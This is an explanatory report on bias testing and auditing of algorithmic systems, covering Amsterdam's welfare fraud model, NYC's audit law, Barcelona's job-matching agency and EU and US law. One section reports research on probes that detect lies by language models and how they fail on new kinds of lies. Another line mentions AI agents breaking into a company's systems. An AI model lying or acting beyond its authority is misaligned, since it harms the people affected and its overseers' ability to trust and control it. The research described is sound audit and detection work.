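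Amsterdam trained its welfare AI on about 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Those records had two weaknesses. City staff had decided which cases were "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

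The journalists at Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sent their own tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. This is how the first model treated people with and without Dutch nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
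| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, and on the last it was harder on Dutch ones. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation, against 47% of the Dutch. With base rates that far apart, the measures are bound to conflict. The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The city can also calculate this measure by checking only the applications that the model flags.

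Before any live use, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were wrongly flagged more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few developers do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased than the caseworkers.

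### Reweighting

The city then retrained the model with different weights on the training records. A common version of this method gives each record the weight

weight = number expected if label and group were unrelated ÷ actual number

Suppose the records cover 100 people with a Western nationality and 100 with a non-Western nationality, and 40 of the Western group and 60 of the non-Western group are labelled investigation worthy (invented figures). If label and group were unrelated, each group would have 50 labelled cases. The 40 Western cases therefore get a weight of 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25, and the 60 non-Western cases get a weight of 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83. For people without the label, the weights are reversed. The model then learns from data in which both groups appear equally likely to deserve investigation.

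In offline tests, the retrained model wrongly flagged nearly the same share of people with Western and non-Western nationalities, and in the city's internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry now marks Smart Check as out of use, but it still lists these advantages and gives no results from the pilot.

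Reweighting improved the city's chosen measure of fairness but widened other gaps between groups. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap too. A city spokesperson later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

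The Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, called for an end to the project in March 2022, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, also objected, warning that correcting for nationality could leave migrant women no better off.

### The live pilot

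In a 2023 pilot, the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the city's register entry. A flag was only advice, and an employee checked it before anyone began a full investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Both groups had also fared worse under the caseworkers. The model also failed at its main task, since it led to more investigations and its flags were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to uncover a real problem.

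The excess of flags probably came from the training data. If the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants had carried over to a population in which 7% deserved investigation (the share that caseworkers flagged), it would have flagged 27% of applicants, nearly nine in ten of them wrongly. The pilot did better than that, but Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the cut-off was too low. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags but not necessarily removed the new bias, which is harder to explain.

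Chance may account for some of the gap. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. That difference has a z-score of about 1.8, just short of statistical significance. The applicants may also have changed in the year or more since the earlier test, and reweighting may have overcorrected. The totals the city released are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. They are also imperfect because the city could not exactly reproduce its original split between training and test data, although Lighthouse Reports found the results substantively the same.

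### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the council that the pilot was over. Groot Wassink later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Not everyone who worked on the model agreed with stopping the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, conceded that the city could not be certain the model wasn't discriminating, but the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that the city would no longer use AI to assess welfare applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had helped build the model, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had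 also found to be biased. The city promised a report on this bias but has postponed it several times.

Stopping was reasonable because, even without the bias, the model had led to more investigations with no clear gain in accuracy. However, the pilot does not show that the caseworkers are fairer, and it was poorly suited to testing this. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare them. But the Pulitzer Center account describes a human reviewing the same applications. If the city had recorded independent decisions by caseworkers on every application, it could have compared them directly with the model's.

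### Pilots and back-tests

In Amsterdam, the model's good offline result did not hold for new applicants, which the city discovered after about 1,600 applications. At pymetrics, models that had to pass a test before release assessed applicants for four years before outsiders published results for each position. The difference is partly due to timing, since a pilot limits the number of people a faulty system can harm, while a back-test starts only after the system has assessed them. But a pilot is often too small to measure a moderate gap, so a developer also needs back-tests, and needs to combine their data over several periods when a single period includes too few people.

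How soon a developer can know the result of a fairness test depends on the measure it uses. An impact ratio can be calculated without data on outcomes, so a vendor like pymetrics could calculate it on a client's first few hundred applicants before the employer sees any recommendations, and hold the model back if it fails. Amsterdam's measure required an investigator's verdict on every flagged application, which took staff time and exposed applicants to scrutiny.

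Neither measure shows whom the system wrongly passes over, since employers seldom see those people work and the city seldom investigates them. Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do, which requires some extra interviews. The equivalent in welfare would be to investigate a random sample of people whom the model had not flagged, most of whom would have done nothing wrong.

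## How independent audits differ from self-assessment

Pymetrics and Amsterdam both tested their own systems with some care, yet outsiders found gaps that neither had reported. Researchers broke pymetrics' results down by job, and journalists checked how often Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. The outsiders used the same data as the developers, but they investigated different questions and were free to publish the answers.

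Independent auditors usually see less than the developer and do their work later. Pymetrics tested each model before release, while the independent analysis of its applications from 2018 to 2022 appeared in 2026. Independent auditors also need funding, and its terms can restrict what they examine. Pymetrics funded its own cooperative audit under a contract that ruled out several questions. An EU research grant funded an audit of Barcelona's employment agency but limited it to bias and fairness, so the auditor did not measure the privacy and governance risks it had noticed. A developer pays for its self-assessment from its own budget and can act on a bad result without telling anyone.

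Publication rights differ from audit to audit. Upstart's monitor could publish its findings but left out the impact ratios. An example from outside fairness is narrower still. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

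### What each level of access allows

| The auditor receives | The auditor can establish | The auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to its own test cases | Whether changing a person's group changes the decision | What happens to the people who really apply |
| Records of real decisions | Selection rates for each job or branch, and their trend over time | Whether the software or the staff caused a gap |
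| The model | How other cut-offs, inputs or fill-in values would change the decisions | Whether the developer could have built a fairer model |
| Training data and code | Whether the model uses a protected attribute, and whether retraining yields a fairer model that performs about as well | How customers use the system after release |

The later rows do not replace the earlier ones. For example, the auditors who read pymetrics' code could not see how real applicants fared. Researchers later obtained the decisions about applicants but could not explain the gaps in them.

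An auditor who can only submit test cases must also trust the developer to return the model's real decisions. For example, a lender could answer a query about a self-employed applicant with the model's decision on a similar applicant who has a salary.

### How much access, data and computing an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more of a model, sending it more queries, or having more computing power. They used a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit, in place of a human auditor. They ran it with many combinations of the three resources and drew curves joining the combinations that performed equally well. The auditor can trade one resource for another where a curve slopes, but where it runs parallel to a resource's axis, adding more of that resource does not improve the audit.

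In the fairness task, the probe estimated how much a model's average prediction differed between two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data, rewarding or penalising this gap so that it varied widely across models. The probe was given 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, along with the model's answers. At the lowest level of access, it received only the model's decisions. Higher levels added the raw scores, then the model's hidden layers, which perform the intermediate calculations between input and output.

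A larger probe cut the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 4 to 10 points if the probe was reasonably large. More access cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

Ordinary statistics point the same way. An auditor who compares approval rates of around 50% with 50 queries per group has a standard error of

√(0.25 ÷ 50 + 0.25 ÷ 50) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points

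Four times as many queries would halve the margin of error in the measured gap between groups. Reading the model's internals wouldn't affect that margin, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs.

The results reversed when the task was to catch a dishonest developer, who sometimes returned the model's answer to a similar input chosen to flip the decision. A probe using only decisions had an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing, no matter how many queries it used. Averaged over all query budgets, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer a further 0.06, and the first hidden layer another 0.05. The total was only about 0.69, so even an auditor with access to the hidden layers would often miss the deception.

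Results on a third task, detecting lies by four large language models, fell between those on the other two. The probe reached an AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. But even with full access and the most data, a probe's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in its training data.

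These numbers won't transfer directly to a bank. The models in the fairness task had only five inputs. The published curves also show the best of 64 runs, picked on the test set, which makes the results look better than they are, just as picking the best of many candidate models does. The direction of the result is more useful than its size. An auditor with little money who wants to know how large a gap is should negotiate for more records before asking for the code. An auditor who suspects that the developer is faking its answers needs to see inside the model or run it independently.

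### Showing that a fairer model exists

Someone who challenges a model in a US disparate-impact case may have to show that a less discriminatory alternative was available. Most claimants can't train a rival to a large commercial model. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that the claimant train only small models and extrapolate from the results.

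Their method estimates a frontier, the lowest prediction error that any model of a given size can reach at each fairness gap. They measure error by cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened, and fairness by the gap in average predictions. A model well above the frontier has room to become fairer without predicting worse. The central result is a formula for an upper bound on the frontier, which in simplified form is

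lowest loss at gap Δ = h(Δ) + C × (1/√N + 1/√D)

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training records. The curve h depends on the population but not on model size, so a larger model or more data moves the whole frontier down without changing its shape. Small models can therefore show where the frontier for a large one lies.

The claimant trains a set of small models, each with a different penalty on the fairness gap, and plots each model's loss against its gap. The lower edge of the plotted points is the frontier for that size. The claimant then fits the formula's constants and plugs in the contested model's size.

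Suppose the lowest loss at a fairness gap of 10 points is 0.62 for a model with 1,000 parameters and 0.57 for one with 4,000, both trained on the same data (invented figures). The term 1/√N halves between them, so limited size adds 0.10 to the first loss and 0.05 to the second. It would add 0.003 for a model with a million parameters, giving a loss of about 0.52. If the lender's own model is that size and has a loss of 0.55 and a gap of 12 points, the formula predicts that the lender could have trained a model that was both more accurate and fairer.

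The claimant needs the developer to provide test data, a small sample of the training data, and the values of N and D. Cen and colleagues calculate that seven small models could be enough, since the full formula has seven constants. In their own experiments, they used far more models, trained with 100 different penalties, three times each, and generated 10,000 artificial records with 20 inputs. The formula fitted the results closely, even though the data broke its assumption that the inputs are unrelated to group membership. However, they varied only the size of the model, not the amount of data.

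The researchers describe the method as cautious because the best small models a claimant finds are rarely the best possible, so the true frontier lies lower. But the method is cautious only if the extrapolation is sound. Several sets of constants fitted the same points about equally well, and curves that nearly match for small models can diverge for a large one. The researchers also suggest choosing a curve that runs below all the points, which would make the method less cautious. A defendant could also object that cross-entropy is not its business goal, much as Upstart and its monitor disagreed about which losses of accuracy mattered. For now, the method looks better suited to persuading a judge to order more disclosure, which its designers also suggest, than to winning the case by itself.

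### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test of compulsory independent audits. It forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result. The employer must post the results online and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

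The auditor computes the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample instead of the selection rate. In the earlier example of a model that passed by race and by sex at 0.84, calculating the ratios for combined groups would reveal the ratio of 0.68 for Black women. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

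The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may pool their data with data from the vendor's other customers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge all positions and employers. With data pooled this way, a vendor with pymetrics' figures could publish a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, even though more than one in six positions showed adverse impact before correction for multiple tests.

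Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied how employers responded in *Null Compliance*. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

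Nobody can say how many of the other employers broke the law, a situation the researchers call null compliance. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law covers its use. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

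Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, nine were below 0.8. That is surprisingly few, since auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Selective publication could explain some of the high ratios, as could pooling data across jobs. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer in the student study had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8.

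An employer can have a sound financial reason not to publish audit results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a claimant win a much larger discrimination case. Publication also did little for applicants, since the students found the reports hard to locate, and none explained its figures well enough to help them decide whether to apply.

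The agency that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, relied on complaints and found few violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", citing poorly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations in a review of 32 companies, where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

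The agency has since become more assertive. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client warning from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division. Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, has made algorithmic decisions one of several priorities, and the firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More inspections could raise the number of published audits, but the ratios in those audits would not be more informative unless the city also required figures for each job.

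### Assurance audits

Many employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues observe that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. An assurance audit is one way around this, because the company that holds the data runs the tests and the auditor gives an opinion on the results, as financial auditors do with a company's accounts. Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) have proposed a framework for such audits of algorithms.

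If the lender reports an impact ratio of 0.88, the auditor recalculates it from the approval counts, traces a sample of applicants back to their files, checks how the lender assigned them to groups, and asks who ran the test and whether that person also built the model. This can expose arithmetic errors, missing records and conflicts of interest without requiring the lender to hand over its model or its full data. The auditor can repeat the check every year at modest cost, and a company that expects it has reason to keep better records.

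But the opinion covers only the test the company chose. In the earlier example, a lender that compared 100 models, each with a true ratio of 0.78, could expect the best of them to measure 0.88. An auditor could accurately confirm that the lender had calculated 0.88 correctly, even though the figure is misleading. To address this, the criteria need to cover how the lender selected the model as well as the final result, including how many models it compared and whether it kept a separate set of records for the final check. Readers of an assurance report should therefore look first at the criteria and who wrote them.

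### The employment agency in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts search a commercial platform called TalentClue and pick a shortlist from the results. *Applied and Filtered*, published in August 2026, follows about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022, through seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
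2. The agency assigns an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the vacancy into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches the platform.
5. The platform returns the matching profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews and hires.

The auditor found gaps when it looked at shortlisting for different kinds of job, although the overall result looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93.

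| Share of candidates shortlisted | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

There was no significant difference for jobs below €15,000. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Some gaps arose before shortlisting, as the vacancies matched to women paid less than those matched to men within 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over, who made up 15.6% of the city's labour force, did not appear in the data. The agency may have failed to register them, search practices or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or an age limit or data-cleaning rule may have removed them.

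The difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%, probably because more candidates competed for each vacancy. The lower rate alone would have halved the gap to about 3 points, so women's relative position seems to have improved too. If the groups were of similar size, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. The agency had no record of a deliberate change that would explain this, and an audit in either year would have described the other year poorly.

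A test of TalentClue alone would have missed most of this. Even if the platform ranked identical profiles of a man and a woman equally in every search, the analyst would still decide what to search for. Analysts can filter by sex and age, and nobody recorded which filters they used, which keywords they typed or why they rejected a candidate. TalentClue did not disclose its ranking method or any fairness tests to the agency or the auditor.

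The audit can't show whether the candidates, the software or the analysts caused the gaps. The data contained nothing on skills or work experience, and a quarter of the records did not state gender. Some of the gap in better-paid jobs may therefore reflect differences in experience, which is a reason to collect the missing data before blaming the software or the analysts.

### Insiders' access and outsiders' questions

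In Barcelona, no single insider could examine the whole system, because the vendor knew how its software ranked people and the agency knew whom it shortlisted. The same division exists wherever an employer leases a hiring tool, so the developer's better access often doesn't extend to the hiring decisions. This weakens the best argument for self-assessment, which is that insiders can examine everything and fix a model before it harms anyone.

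Insiders may also prefer not to look for unfairness. Wright and colleagues call this deliberate ignorance, where an employer avoids measuring a gap so that it has no damaging figure to disclose in court. The US examiners who found fairer alternatives to credit card lenders' models had little technical advantage over the lenders, but they had no reason to avoid looking.

An outside auditor whom the employer chooses and pays wants its contract renewed. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes compliance software that Eticas, Barcelona's auditor, also develops. Eticas's audit recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluation providers, a service that firms like Eticas could sell. The changes between 2017 and 2022 support that recommendation, but an auditor's independence still depends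 on who pays and who may publish the findings, as well as on whether the auditor works for the developer.

Records of decisions for each job are probably the most valuable thing outsiders can obtain. They exposed the gaps at pymetrics and in Barcelona, and a company can supply them without revealing how its model works.

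## What the law requires and accepts as proof

From December 2027, EU law will require developers of hiring, credit and benefits systems to examine those systems for bias, and will let nearly all of these developers certify the result themselves. US federal law has no such general requirement. It makes some unequal effects unlawful, so a company tests mainly to learn whether it could lose a lawsuit. If it is sued, the test results can help either side.

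### Internal control under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists many of these by use, including employment, credit, education and welfare. Before releasing one, the provider (usually the developer) has to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Who does the checking depends on the type of system, under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43*:

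| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education, welfare | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully follows official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires | 2 August 2028 |

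A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. If the police or an immigration service will use a biometric system, a public supervisory authority assesses it instead.

The Act calls a provider's assessment of its own system "internal control." Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps: the provider verifies that its quality management complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process matches that documentation. Nobody outside the company has to see the fairness test before release. A lender or hiring vendor may assess itself whether or not it follows the official standards, but a biometrics provider may do so only if it follows them.

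The Commission may extend outside assessment to hiring and lending, taking into account how well internal control protects people's rights and whether there are enough notified bodies. There are not enough at present. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, lists the kinds of system that a body can seek approval to assess, and biometrics is the only Annex III use on the list.

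The same amendment set the dates in the table, postponing the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. Designs on the market before the new date are exempt from the duties until they change significantly. A vendor that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design to private employers for years without assessing it.

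A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But for a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset don't count as substantial. A broadly written plan could therefore allow retraining that moves the impact ratio well below 0.8 without a new assessment. Providers can also exempt an Annex III system by declaring that it poses no significant risk, if they document their reasons and register the system. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals, so most credit and applicant scores should stay covered.

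### Bias checks and sensitive data

Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Unlike the four-fifths rule, it sets no metric or threshold.

To compare ethnic groups, a provider has to know people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as a special category of data, like health and religion. (Sex and age are not special categories.) The amendment puts the permission to use such data in a new Article 4a. The use must be strictly necessary, and the provider must meet these conditions:

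- It can't do the job with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records.
- It restricts reuse, applies strong security and documents who has access.
- It gives no other party the data or access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties makes independent audits harder. On a plain reading, it covers outside auditors, who may have to work from the developer's totals, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. The duty to delete also limits repeat testing, because a provider that corrects a bias and then deletes its ethnicity data can't run the same comparison on the next version of the model.

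Article 4a also extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers of other systems. An employer can now back-test a vendor's tool on its own applicants by ethnicity, though the article does not require this. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 that such processing be allowed only when strictly necessary. The legislators kept that condition. The Act also permits live pilots before release but does not require them.

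### The draft standard on bias

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 10 of the EU AI Act leaves out. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The presumption doesn't extend to equality law, under which a rejected applicant can still sue.

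The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, covers assessing and treating bias, whether it comes from data or from algorithm design choices, according to the German standards body's project page (DIN, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, 2026). Work began in November 2024, and the current draft is dated November 2026.

According to Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026), the draft requires a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, the provider must choose and justify a measure, and it must set its tolerance for error before testing. All of this goes into a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that no system can do best on every measure at once.

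The lender in the earlier example could choose equal error rates, which its model satisfies exactly, but it would then have to justify passing over the impact ratio of 0.76. It might still fail, because the draft requires a provider to show that its system is acceptable, much like the pessimist's rule of Himmelreich and colleagues. With only 90 repayers in group B, the margin of error on the difference in wrongful refusal rates is about plus or minus 11 percentage points. If the lender had set a tolerance of 5 points, it couldn't rule out a larger gap with this data. It would need about 740 repayers in each group to do so, even if the measured rates were identical.

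That test is demanding, and setting the tolerance in advance removes one way to cheat. The draft is weaker on what happens after release, because it requires providers to test the data and the system's output but only recommends testing outcomes in the real world. A city could therefore comply without collecting the kind of evidence that led Amsterdam to end its pilot.

The draft went out for public comment in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that if the result at this stage is positive, the organisations skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reports criticism that the faster procedure and a smaller drafting group weaken consensus. So far only the standard on quality management has appeared in the Official Journal, in October 2026.

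### Who decides what counts as fair

Napolitano objects that companies choose the fairness measure and how much error to accept, and then assess themselves against both. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. A rejected applicant has no right to know in advance which measure or error tolerance the company chose.

Discrimination is then discovered only if someone outside the company looks for it. The campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook showed one set of French ads for preschool teaching jobs to women 93% of the time, and ads for mechanic jobs to women 6% of the time, though the advertisers had targeted neither sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled in 2025 that Facebook's ad system discriminated. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling. It had argued that the algorithm only sought the people most interested, like a sports brand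 advertising in a sports magazine. A company that held this view could choose a fairness measure consistent with it.

People also disagree about whether private standards bodies should settle such questions. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* observed that these bodies would have to go beyond technical matters and make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. The inquiry followed a complaint from a non-governmental organisation and closed in November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways to make the drafting more open.

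Providers probably need some choice of fairness measure, because a single measure would suit some uses badly, but their choice need not be secret. If providers had to publish the bias profile, applicants and researchers could dispute the choice before the system was used to judge many people.

### Disparate impact after 2025

US companies have a reason to test even where no law requires it. A company sued for disparate impact has to justify its model, and may still lose if a less discriminatory alternative exists. It is easiest to prepare for both arguments before release. Black and colleagues point out that mortgage lenders have a further reason to test, because a 1975 law makes them publish data on individual loans, which outsiders can search for gaps between groups.

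The federal government has turned against the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The CFPB then removed the doctrine from Regulation B, its rule implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the hiring guidelines guides the executive branch but doesn't bind judges.

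How much of the doctrine survives depends on where it is written down:

- **Employment.** Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an agency can't repeal it. Applicants can still sue.
- **Housing and mortgages.** The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.
- **Other loans.** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact in so many words. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read it into the statute, and that the CFPB's change does not settle the matter. The Supreme Court has never decided it, so the doctrine is weakest here.

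A lender that stops testing is counting on favorable treatment from the courts as well as from the current administration. Borrowers generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a model released today could come under different regulators in that time.

### What a bad result can cost

Suppose the lender measures an impact ratio of 0.76 and releases the model anyway. In a lawsuit, the claimant's lawyers can demand the lender's internal documents. The test result would help them show the unequal effect, and it would prove that the lender knew about it. A more thorough search for fairer models could increase the lender's legal risk, because if it had found one and rejected it, its own memo would help show that an alternative existed.

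Some companies respond by testing through their lawyers, since US courts generally protect confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The law firm DLA Piper sells "attorney-client privileged analyses" of AI systems to companies in health care, insurance, finance and employment, though its offer doesn't show how many companies use the service.

Privilege protects the analysis but not the underlying facts, so a claimant who obtains the lender's decisions can recalculate the ratio. A company that wants to rely on a favorable test in court usually has to give up privilege over related tests. Privilege also makes published results harder to interpret, because a developer could compare a hundred models in a privileged first round, then run an open test on the winner, and readers would never learn about the other 99.

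Acting on the result carries legal risk too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had done well. The Court held that discarding results for that reason is disparate treatment unless the employer has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. But the Court also said that an employer may consider how to design a fair test before anyone takes it. That favours checking a model before release, when no applicant has yet been scored. Some remedies remain illegal even then, since Title VII forbids employers to set different cut-offs by race.

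### Rules that give credit for testing

A few laws are meant to reward companies that look for problems. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prevents a lender's self-test from being used against it, provided the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. Regulation B limits this protection to tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers. Analyses of existing loan files are not covered, so the 0.76 that the lender calculated from old applications is not protected. A swap test with invented applicants might qualify, though the rule predates AI models of this kind.

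California goes further in employment. Under Civil Rights Council rules in force since October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of testing, is relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. Relevant factors include the quality, scope and recency of the tests, the results, and what the employer did about them. Employers must also keep data from automated decisions for four years, which gives claimants and auditors records to examine. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses to notify people about automated decisions on matters such as hiring.

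California is moving to create independent oversight of AI in workplaces through two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, according to *California creates independent AI auditors* (Belsky, 2026). The report also raises the question of who would supervise the auditors.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave companies a defence if they discovered and cured a violation through testing or internal review while following a recognised risk-management framework. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026 and reopened negotiations over its terms. The 2024 wording is still a useful example of how a law can reward testing, but it may not reflect companies' current duties.

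California's approach seems the soundest of these. A law that rewarded any test would encourage superficial tests, and New York City's audit law has shown that a published ratio can mean little when the company may pool its data. The California rules also consider how a company responded to its results, so a company that found a ratio of 0.76 and fixed the problem is in a better position than one that never tested.

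### Mobley v. Workday

*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes the main US case on whether a hiring tool's vendor is liable as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after he was rejected for more than 100 positions at companies that used its software. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability.

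The federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer under federal law because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves. The ruling allowed the claims to proceed but did not find that the software had discriminated. Other plaintiffs have since joined, and in June 2026 the judge was considering whether Workday could also be liable under California law.

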